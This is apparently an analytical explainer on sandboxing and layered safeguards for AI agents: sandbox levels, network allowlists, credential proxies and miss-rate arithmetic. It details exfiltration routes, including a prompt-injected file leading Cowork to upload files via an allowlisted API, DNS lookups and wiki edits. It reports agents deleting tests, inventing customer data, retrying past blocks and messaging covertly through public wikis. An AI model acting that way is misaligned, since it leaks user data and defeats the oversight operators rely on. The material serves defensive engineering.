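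Claude Code has to work with the projects and tools on a developer's own computer. Its local sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, the agent's commands can read files but can write only inside the workspace, and they cannot connect to the network. These limits also apply to any program that a command starts. If a command needs more access, Claude Code can ask the user for permission.

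Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer prompts should ease approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure whether sandboxing reduced harm. It also comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and settings may suit the sandbox unusually well.

The built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not Claude Code's own file tools, hooks and MCP servers, which run directly on the computer. When no one will be approving actions, Anthropic says this sandbox isn't enough by itself and recommends running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

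Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's computer. Its typical user can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so approval prompts would offer little protection. Anthropic put the agent in a local virtual machine that can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user selects and Claude's configuration folder. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent took full control inside the virtual machine.

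### Moving the agent loop out

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Nothing outside the machine could grant the agent an exception, unlike in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox can. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault.

Anthropic moved the agent's loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

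That argument is fair for code the agent writes and runs, but it doesn't cover flaws in the loop's own software. Since the move, an attacker who exploited one would start on the user's computer instead of inside the virtual machine. The loop also handles text from files and web pages, some of which may be hostile. Given how often Anthropic found faults in components it had built itself, operators should count the loop among the software they have to trust.

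Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, they tended to break when it updated, and some had to connect to other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would with any other software. Each server they allow gives the agent a way to act that the virtual machine doesn't restrict.

### A scale of enforcement strength

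People use "sandbox" for anything from a setting that programs may ignore to a separate machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by a developer known as georgebuilds, proposes a five-level scale to tell them apart. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and recommends it for comparing products. Community reviewers have not yet finalized the taxonomy.

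| Level | How the limit works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it | An agent with all the user's rights |
| 1 | The program can ignore it or use an exception | A network setting that programs may skip |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, but an operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock, Seatbelt or seccomp |
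| 4 | The thing to protect, or the route to it, doesn't exist inside | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

The taxonomy applies the scale separately to seven areas, including files, the network and secrets. A product can therefore score 4 for separating the agent from the host and 0 for its network limits, in which case the agent can still send out everything it can read. A limit enforced inside a sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox, because a program that escapes is no longer subject to the limit.

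*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a fuller text of the scheme, reduces a limit to level 1 if it has any escape hatch. Claude Code's built-in sandbox therefore seems to deserve a 1 in its ordinary configuration, because a process outside it can run commands without the sandbox. Yet georgebuilds gives it a 3 for isolation, which describes Seatbelt and bubblewrap rather than the product as people normally use it. An operator who compares products should check whether a score describes the isolation mechanism or the product in normal use.

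The scale measures the type of enforcement, not the quality of the software. Landlock and gVisor both score 3 for isolation, although an attacker would have to defeat them in quite different ways. A product can score 4 even if flaws have been found in its hypervisor. TechRadar adds that nearly all of the first 26 product scores came from documentation rather than hands-on tests, and that the taxonomy does not cover what happens after a sandbox fails. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions for a supplier than as a ranking.

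### Bad edits inside the workspace

An agent asked to fix a failing test might correct the program or delete the test. The operating system allows both changes because each writes to a permitted file in the project folder. A stronger boundary would not prevent the deletion, since it happens inside the boundary.

The damage may also appear later, outside the sandbox. If the agent adds a harmful line of code to the project, the line does nothing to the host while it stays in the sandbox. But when the developer runs the program normally, or the company installs it on its servers, the line runs with whatever access the program has.

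Sandlock can keep the agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user has seen them, then apply or discard all of them. This lets people undo a mistake, but only if they or another model notice it, and it can't take back a message the agent has already sent. Isolation also doesn't keep files private from the model's supplier. Anthropic notes that any file Claude reads goes to the company providing the model, with or without a sandbox.

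### Activity hidden from security tools

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack in programs and files. When business customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't inspect Claude's work. The virtual machine that confines Claude also keeps the software out, so the software detects only one opaque process.

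Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of what happened inside, but acknowledges that these aren't the same as live monitoring. A security team that reads about a suspicious action an hour later can investigate it but can't stop it. SideKernel gives administrators less visibility, because Prasakis has not yet added logs of the files and processes inside its virtual machine.

Process sandboxes largely avoid this problem because the commands they run remain ordinary processes on the host, where existing security software can usually monitor them. A company that needs both a separate kernel and live monitoring has to install monitoring software inside the virtual machine too. That software should send its records out of the machine as it creates them, because an agent that took control of the machine could alter any records kept there.

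## Network rules and credentials

An agent in a container or virtual machine usually still needs the network, if only to download packages and call its model, and it could send out any file it can read over the same connection. Anthropic therefore says that file limits and network limits are both necessary. A hijacked agent can send out those files if its network access isn't limited, and limiting only the network leaves it able to tamper with the system until it gets a connection.

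### Blocking everything except named destinations

Operators usually start with default-deny egress, where programs in the sandbox can contact only destinations that someone has permitted. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that the cloud version of Codex turns internet access off by default while the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox starts with no permitted domains and asks the user when a command needs a new one. NVIDIA recommends a similar default, along with a company-wide blocklist that users cannot override.

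An allowlist can identify destinations by IP address or by domain name. A firewall can enforce an address list on every program, whatever protocol it uses. But a large website may have many addresses, change them often and share them with other sites, so address lists tend to break or to permit too much. Most agent products list domains instead, such as pypi.org, the main source of Python packages. They enforce the list with a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays permitted requests and refuses the rest.

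The proxy is useful only if programs can't go around it. Many programs use a proxy because they are configured to, but Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that some ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. The operator has to close every other route, so a program that skips the proxy can't connect.

Rules can restrict the type of request as well as its destination. Codex operators can limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information. This blocks most uploads, although a GET request can still carry some data in its URL.

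Claude Code and NVIDIA differ on how long an approval should last. Claude Code adds an approved host to the user's allowlist, so later commands can use it without another prompt. NVIDIA says the user should approve each exception separately. This rule is stricter, but it would produce many prompts unless the allowlist already covered ordinary work.

### One request from sandbox to server

Suppose the failing test from the earlier example needs a missing package, and the agent runs a command to download it from pypi.org. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine has no network card, so the request can go only to a proxy on the host.

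The proxy finds pypi.org on its allowlist and looks up the address itself. It checks the address because a harmless-looking name can point to a machine on the company's internal network or to the service that gives cloud computers their credentials. *Tracekit Box* refuses such addresses even if the name is on the list. A separate component then checks the request against its policy and records the decision. The proxy connects to the address it checked, since a second lookup could return a different one.

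Web traffic is normally encrypted with the TLS protocol, but the opening message usually names the intended site in readable form. The proxy compares that name with the one the agent requested, and closes the connection if they differ or if the name is hidden. If the names match, the proxy relays data it can't read, unless the operator has set it up to decrypt. A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate in place of the website's, so someone has to configure the programs in the sandbox to trust that certificate.

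Each point on the route can check something different:

| Point | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Whether the list permits the name | What the program will send |
| Address check | Whether the name leads to a forbidden machine | Which account the program will use |
| Proxy without decryption | Destination, port and stated site name | The contents of the request |
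| Proxy with decryption | Also the method, account and contents | Whether the user wanted the request |
| Destination server | The account and its permissions | Whether an attacker prompted the request |

If a script tried to upload the credentials file to an unlisted server, the proxy would hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host decided whether to allow it. Nothing inside the virtual machine can approve the connection.

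### Name lookups and package downloads

A program looks up a name through the domain name system (DNS), which passes any name it has no stored answer for to a server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner therefore receives whatever text the program put in the name, even if the program never connects to the site. A filter that controls only connections does not stop data from leaving this way.

The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found that data could leave an Amazon service for running agents' code through DNS lookups, which the service allowed even in a mode labelled as having no network access. Amazon called this intended behaviour, advised customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode, and recommended a DNS firewall. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 case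 in which an OpenAI research agent used DNS lookups to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox.

NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers. This helps only if those servers also refuse unfamiliar names, because otherwise they forward any text hidden in the name. *Tracekit Box* does lookups on the host and doesn't look up an unlisted name until a person approves it.

Package downloads need their own rules because some package services fetch material from elsewhere at a caller's request. *Tracekit Box* includes a preset for the Go programming language's package proxy but warns that this proxy could relay a project's data to others. A company's internal package service may also have faults and wider network access than the sandbox. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a service before the attack on Hugging Face.

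GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws four rules from that incident. Operators should block the functions of a package service that downloads never need, such as administration. They should let the service contact only the registries it serves. They should monitor it, which is fairly easy because ordinary downloads are short and repetitive. They should also secure any internal service that an untrusted agent can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

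Codex's cloud version installs packages before the agent starts, which avoids most downloads while the agent works. The setup scripts that install them have full internet access, but the agent's access is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that secrets are available only during setup and are removed before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a malicious package that runs code during installation could read them and send them over the internet, so the setup script needs as much care as the agent's own limits.

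### An attacker's account at an approved address

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through a domain on its allowlist. The domain belonged to Anthropic's API, which Cowork has to contact to work. Simon Willison, a software developer, reported the finding in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026).

Anthropic describes an attack in which Claude followed instructions hidden in a malicious file in the user's folder. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's service with the attacker's key, so the files went to an account from which the attacker could download them. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's service was on its list of allowed destinations. The model failed to resist the injection, but the virtual machine and the destination check both worked as designed.

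Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available at an allowed destination. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its own API, it also allowed uploads to any customer's account, including an attacker's.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from one sent by another customer's program.

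The repair addresses the right problem, but the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it. The agent couldn't easily reach a proxy on the host. The repair also covers only Anthropic's API. Codex's preset list of common dependencies has about 70 domains, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak out.

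Before adding a domain to the allowlist, an operator should work out what a stranger with an account there could receive from the agent. Allowing a site that only serves files gives the agent fairly little power, but allowing one that stores uploads, sends messages or runs code gives it much more. Such a site may need a decrypting proxy that checks the account as well as the domain.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

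Agents often get access to credentials by accident. The audit of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in shell startup files, in configuration files that any user could read, and in settings files in the agents' workspaces. The paper's architecture moves them all into a separate program that runs beside each agent and adds the right key to each outgoing request.

*Tracekit Box* gives the agent a random placeholder string, which the agent uses as if it were the real key. If the string appears in the right header of a request to the exact host that the operator chose for that secret, the proxy replaces it with the real key. If the string appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it and records the attempt. The proxy also removes the real key from replies, in case the server repeats it.

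*CapSeal* (2026) traces the idea to key-management services that offer "use without export", which lets a program use a key without receiving a copy. Those services assume the program is trustworthy. An agent may not be, so the proxy must also limit where the key goes.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of this kind of protection on one platform. A request to the approved service had to succeed with the credential attached, so a sandbox that was merely offline would fail. Requests to sites that repeat back whatever they receive had to arrive without the credential. All five probes of the link between credential and host passed. Five probes can show that the mechanism works in normal use, but they are weak evidence of how it would withstand a determined attacker.

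A proxy can also check what a request would do before attaching the key. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the version-control program in the sandbox has only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. The proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token only after checking that credential and the contents of the request, including whether the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch.

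Without such checks, hiding the key from an agent protects against theft but not misuse. If the key allows its holder to delete a project, an agent that has only a placeholder can still delete the project through the proxy.

### Permissions that limit the damage

The permissions attached to a credential determine how much damage its misuse can do. A read-only database role lets an agent look up records, but the database rejects any attempt to change or delete them. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. Read-only access still exposes every record the role covers, so a support agent might need a role limited to a few columns or a single customer's records.

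Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment has, on average, half an hour to use it. The short lifetime helps against a thief who finds the token in an old log, but less against an automated attack that finishes in seconds. A narrow scope helps in both cases because it limits what a stolen token can do. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's secure storage, and the virtual machine gets a reduced-scope token for one session. An administrator can cancel that token without affecting the user's own access.

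This is easier if the agent has its own identity. An agent using the user's identity gets all the user's permissions, including those left over from old projects, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the user or the agent acted. With a separate identity, an administrator can give the agent fewer permissions and revoke them without affecting the user's. But a shared agent with its own permissions might do something for an employee that the employee isn't allowed to do, so the service also needs to check who made the request. Anthropic considers it an open question which identity an agent should use, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

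Identity also matters when several agents share a computer but have different network rules. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent its own proxy. On Linux, each sandbox has to present a random token to connect, so one agent can't use another's proxy and its permissions.

### The credentials file, with these limits in place

*Tracekit Box* copies a project into the virtual machine without its credential files, so an agent that followed the doctored setup notes would find no credentials to send. If the agent needs to call a paid service, the sandbox holds a placeholder that is useless to anyone who receives it.

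Some secrets may still have to go inside the sandbox, because *Tracekit Box* inserts keys only into the headers of web requests and many databases expect a password in another form. The operator could give the agent a one-hour, read-only password for a test database. The proxy would block the upload to the outsider's server. If the outsider instead used an account on a permitted site, the password upload might succeed. The outsider could then read test data for at most an hour, and only if the database was reachable from outside.

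Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have stopped the leak in Anthropic's phishing exercise. They let commands read the standard cloud credentials file, and they let the user, whom the attacker had already fooled, decide whether to allow connections to a new domain. Administrators can close this gap by denying access to credential folders and blocking unlisted domains without asking the user.

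### Whether the limits hold whatever the model intends

Anthropic rightly argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. The proxy also blocks unlisted domains, whatever led the agent to request them. But the model's intentions still matter for everything the operator has permitted, such as what it writes to a database it can edit.

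The guarantee also depends on correct configuration, and some defaults weaken it. If a component of Claude Code's sandbox is missing, the product displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless an administrator has configured it to stop instead. Sandboxed commands inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, which may include passwords. When an administrator lists permitted domains, developers can add others unless a separate setting prevents it.

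Network rules also depend on the proxy enforcing them correctly. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the site name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted sites. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the startup AIR found a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product, that could let agents send data outside the approved network. *Tracekit Box* reports that its developer found nine faults, all since fixed, by feeding malformed input to the proxy and other parts.

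Finally, no permitted service may have a wider reach than the agent is supposed to have. This is the hardest condition to check because it depends on other people's software. A service can add an upload function or develop a fault after the operator has approved it, without any change to the allowlist. GitLab describes the risk as the allowlist giving an agent the reach of any destination it can take over. An agent that is better at finding faults can use more of that reach.

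### Agents whose work needs the open web

Coding agents can work under strict network rules with only a modest drop in success rate. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy permitted 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks the researchers showed were solvable under the policy, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

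Most of that loss probably didn't come from the network rules. When Davidovich and colleagues removed only the administrator rights, the success rate fell to 66.9%. The network rules, the read-only files and some further privilege limits together lowered it by only another 1.8 percentage points. The official solutions to the tasks used 21 domains that weren't on the list, but the network rules alone made just one of the 89 tasks impossible. For the others, the agent could get equivalent material from a permitted site.

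In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, the strict policy roughly tripled the median cost of a run, mainly because the agent rebuilt tools or looked for other data when its usual route was blocked. In runs with at least one blocked connection, agents made about ten blocked attempts on average. An operator can reduce this waste by listing in advance the domains a task needs, although OpenAI acknowledges that finding them may take trial and error.

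The results don't apply to an agent that researches a market or checks a news story. Nobody can list its sources in advance, and other sites often can't replace the one it needs. Allowing the whole web removes most of the protection, even if the operator intends the agent only to read. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), Willison describes agents whose web access was supposedly controlled for a research benchmark. They found that they could edit public wikis and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks.

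When an agent needs open web access, it is more practical to limit the data and credentials it holds than the sites it can reach. The agent can run in a sandbox with no private files or valuable credentials, so that it has little to leak. It can then pass its findings to a second agent that has the private files but no open web access. The findings may still contain injected instructions, and Anthropic warns against trusting them more than raw web pages just because one's own agent produced them. The second agent's network rules must therefore prevent leaks even if the first agent passes on an attack.

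## How the layers combine and interfere

When one agent browses the open web and passes its findings to a second agent that holds the private files, data leaks only if the second agent follows an injected instruction and the network rules let the data out. How much safer this is than relying on one safeguard depends largely on how often both safeguards fail in the same situation.

### Miss rates and expected loss

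A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. If m₁ is the first check's miss rate, and m₂ is the second check's miss rate on the actions that the first one missed, the chance that a harmful action passes both is

P = m₁ × m₂

Suppose the first check misses 5% of harmful actions and the second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so 1% of harmful actions pass both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 2.5% get through. If it misses everything the first missed, 5% get through and the second check adds nothing. The average miss rates are 5% and 20% in all three cases, so an operator can't calculate the combined rate from these averages alone.

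The uncertainty grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

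An infrastructure control that blocks an action counts as one more check in this formula. It can also limit the damage from actions that nothing blocked. The expected loss from each harmful attempt is

L = P × D

where D is the average damage if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic divides risk in the same way. It says that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the probability of a failure, while the possible damage has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access.

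To continue the example, suppose that 1% of harmful attempts pass both checks, and that a successful attempt on a live customer database costs €1 million. The expected loss is €10,000 per attempt. If a sandbox limits the agent to a test copy, where a successful attempt costs only €10,000, the expected loss falls to €100. If the sandbox also fails in 1% of the cases where both checks have failed, the expected loss is 1% × (0.99 × €10,000 + 0.01 × €1 million), or €199. If it fails in half of those cases, perhaps because the mistake that let the attempt past the checks also let it out of the sandbox, the expected loss is €5,050.

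Expected loss is an average, so a 1% chance of losing €1 million counts the same as a certain loss of €10,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should value the cap on damage at more than the expected loss it prevents. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way in April 2026, when it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large for release.

### False alarms add up too

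Each additional check also stops some harmless work. If one check wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions, another stops 3%, and their errors are independent, together they stop 4.94% (1 − 0.98 × 0.97). The total would be 5% if they never stopped the same harmless action and 3% if their errors overlapped completely. Overlapping errors slightly reduce false alarms, but they also let more harmful actions get past both checks. At a 4.94% false alarm rate, an agent that takes 20 harmless actions has about a 64% chance of being stopped needlessly at least once.

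Some monitors raise far more false alarms than this. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

An operator can reduce false alarms by blocking an action only when two checks agree. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does this by having its second stage review only what the first stage has flagged. As described earlier, this greatly reduced false alarms but let more harmful actions through. Adding a second check can therefore let fewer or more harmful actions through, depending on whether either check can block an action alone.

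### Two checks, separately and together

Researchers at Meta measured both effects on the same recorded agent runs. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe an open-source set of runtime checks. One of them, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans the text an agent receives for typical jailbreak wording. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a much larger model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. The results on the AgentDojo benchmark were:

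| Checks switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Of the attacks that succeeded with no checks, PromptGuard 2 missed about 43% and AlignmentCheck about 16%. If their errors were independent, about 1.2% of all attacks would have succeeded against the two checks together. The measured rate was 1.75%, because AlignmentCheck missed about 23% of the attacks that PromptGuard 2 had missed. The overlap in missed attacks is modest, probably because the two checks examine different parts of the conversation. PromptGuard 2 alone reduced task completion by 0.7 percentage points, AlignmentCheck alone by 4.6, and both together by 5.1, which is close to the sum of the separate reductions.

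PromptGuard 2 seems worth adding for an operator who already runs AlignmentCheck, since it removes about 40% of the remaining successful attacks and lowers task completion by only 0.4 points. However, the recordings contained only one type of attack, the agents couldn't react to a block, and no attacker could adapt to the checks.

An attack success rate alone doesn't show which layer stopped the failed attacks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) records the traffic between an agent and its model and sorts the attacks into four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops itself, the model attempts the action but the agent software blocks it, or the attack succeeds.

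These counts also give an estimate of m₂. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks the model stops 950, the harness blocks 25 and 25 succeed. The overall success rate is only 2.5%, but the harness missed half of the attacks that reached it. If the operator switched to a less resistant model, the success rate could rise sharply.

Han's experiments also suggest that a harness can make the model itself more resistant. Labelling untrusted content before it reached the model made the model markedly better at recognising malicious content.

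### What makes safeguards fail together

A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents running on the same model, one of them a safety advisor, operate the plant while an attacker sends them misleading messages. The advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority when the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, but vetoed the same requests when it was GPT-5.4-mini.

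Using different models should help. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models, and each model lost control of the plant in 8.7% to 12.1% of them. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. These failures seem roughly independent, although Lee and colleagues call them nearly disjoint. At the measured rates, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model if the failures were independent, and 65 would if they never overlapped.

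Roughly independent failures still support pairing an agent with a judge from another developer. A panel that acted only when all four models agreed would have blocked every attack in this set. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and such a panel would also block a legitimate action whenever any one member raised a false alarm.

An attack can also mislead the agent and the judge directly if both read it. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, partly for this reason. Anthropic also uses a separate probe to scan those results before the agent receives them and add a warning if they look like an injection. An attack therefore has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to make a call that the classifier accepts.

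This design works less well when the agent and the classifier rely on the same trusted source. Both give weight to the user's wishes, so an attacker who fools the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, can mislead both. Subagents create a similar problem because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested would look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task and again when the subagent returns results.

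Safeguards that look separate on a diagram can fail together if they share credentials. If an agent's work token also allows edits to the network allowlist, one stolen token defeats both the permission limits and the network rules. An agent that can edit or switch off a check doesn't need to evade it, so the check's measured miss rate no longer applies.

A single administrator can have the same effect. Someone who writes the harness rules, chooses the permitted domains and approves the exceptions may make the same wrong assumption in all three, and an attacker who deceives that person may get past all three.

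Dividing the work among several people can make gaps in the policies harder to spot. Baracaldo finds that organisations spread their policies across model training, guardrails and access controls, with no unified view, and she argues for managing them in a single control plane. However, an account that could change every policy there would be a very valuable target. A sensible compromise is to let administrators view all the policies together but require separate accounts to change each layer's rules.

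### The Swiss cheese picture

People often explain defence in depth with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made popular. Each safeguard is a slice, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

The Swiss cheese model correctly emphasizes whether the holes line up rather than the number of slices. It describes accidents better than attacks, because an accident needs holes that happen to line up, while an attacker can search for a way through and try again after each failure. The model also makes the slices look independent, but one safeguard can control another. In Claude Code, deceiving the process that decides whether a command runs in the sandbox can open a hole in two slices at once. The model also leaves out false alarms and limits on damage. A slice with no holes would look perfect even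 if it stopped all useful work.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI models with seven general ways the techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns training, so it doesn't show how much a model's failures overlap with those of a harness or a sandbox. They deliberately left out monitoring and similar controls, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from alignment techniques.

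They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to one that fails less often. Suppose an operator already has a check that misses 5% of harmful actions. By the earlier formula, adding a second check that misses only 10% overall, but 60% of what the first missed, gives a combined miss rate of 3%. Adding one that misses 20% overall, but whose errors are independent of the first check's, gives 1%.

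### Replacing one safeguard with another

Strong limits in one layer can justify weaker checks in another. Anthropic offers a ready-made development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. Claude Code's local sandbox has a similar purpose, and it greatly reduced approval prompts in Anthropic's internal use.

Replacing human approvals with a sandbox can reduce damage on average. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. Without their approvals, about 16% more dangerous commands would run (1 / 0.864 ≈ 1.16). A sandbox would make up for this if it cut the average damage per dangerous command by about 14%, and a good one should do far better. If reviewers caught 90% of dangerous commands, removing the reviewers would let ten times as many run, and the sandbox would have to cut the average damage by 90%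 to break even.

The averages don't show that a sandbox and an approval prompt prevent different harms. A sandbox won't stop the agent from deleting a test inside the project folder, for example, or sending a foolish message through a permitted email tool. Before removing approval prompts, an operator should check which harmful actions only the prompts would catch, and keep prompts for those actions.

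Anthropic says that when limits on the environment aren't available, the model and the classifiers around it have to compensate, and that it designed auto mode for this situation. This protection is usually weaker than limiting the environment, because a classifier makes harm less likely but doesn't limit the damage from actions it misses.

Operators may also respond to better safeguards by giving agents more access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If new safeguards make a failure ten times less likely but the added access makes it ten times more damaging, the expected damage stays the same.

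### When safeguards get in each other's way

One safeguard can make another less effective. For instance, the virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork also keeps out a company's security software. How well a harness's guardrails work can also depend on the model. Lee and colleagues ran their control room with no optional guardrails and then with all ten. With the guardrails on, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

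That 2.1-point rise is weak evidence that the guardrails did harm, because with about 288 sessions in each condition it could easily be chance. Even the 6.9-point improvement is borderline. On average, the advisor lowered the success rate by only about three points for both models.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails respond to clearly structured requests, while Claude more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose. If that's right, changing the model may weaken a harness even if its code stays the same, so operators who change the model should retest the two together.

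Retries can also undermine a check. Suppose a check misses 20% of harmful attempts, and a blocked agent tries up to twice more, varying its approach enough that the check's errors are independent. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The same check is therefore much weaker against a persistent model than against one that has learned to accept a refusal. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row helps, but an agent may get through before reaching it.

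### Blocked agents on τ-Bench

A block prevents one action, but the agent still has to finish its task another way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens next on τ-Bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agents must follow rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking.

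The researchers tested two fairly small open models in three designs. In the simplest, the harness carried out every action the model proposed. The second added a planning stage and a verifier that could reject an action and request another. The third also gave the verifier the company's written rules. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the harness carried out the last one anyway. In each run, one model played every role. Each model attempted 165 tasks three times under each design, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

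The table compares the simplest design with the third.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Tokens used in the third design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, then 23.3% | 0%, then 0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%, then 21.5% | 0%, then 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, then 25.3% | 0.7%, then 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
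| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%, then 5.5% | 2.6%, then 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

Sah and colleagues call the extra burden the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues highlighted this study of customer transactions in the review described earlier. The review's 94% figure for blocked unsafe actions applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop and is based on proposed actions, not tasks.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to agents finding other unsafe routes, but the original data give this explanation little support. Safe completion was about as rare without the verifier, so blocking can't have been the main cause of the low rate. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent stalled or repeated itself until it ran out of turns.

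Most of the unsafe successes came from invented information. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode, which the simulated shop accepted. An audit found invented or unsupported data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes in the shop. This seems inconsistent with a verifier that stops 94% of violations, unless it failed to recognise most invented data as a violation. Sah and colleagues say that verifiers that judge only from text struggle to establish where a value came from.

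The verifier sometimes helped. In one airline task, it rejected a booking change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity. The agent then asked for the missing details and completed the task safely.

Rejections and ordinary tool errors also seemed to worsen each other's effects. In the two designs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when neither occurred, 18.7% with only rejections, 13.1% with only tool errors, and 7.7% with both. Harder tasks probably produce more of both, so the combination may not have caused the whole drop. But an agent that receives refusals from a classifier and unexplained errors from a sandbox may well have similar trouble.

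Stronger models may recover better. For example, when Davidovich and colleagues put coding agents under strict limits, the agents' task success fell only slightly. Dantas and colleagues also give their lowest certainty rating to the τ-Bench finding, which nobody has independently replicated.

Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain from an earlier tool result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) provides some evidence that simple rules like this can help. In that study, short programs checked each tool call's arguments against the state of the database before the call ran. These checks improved both safety and task success, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

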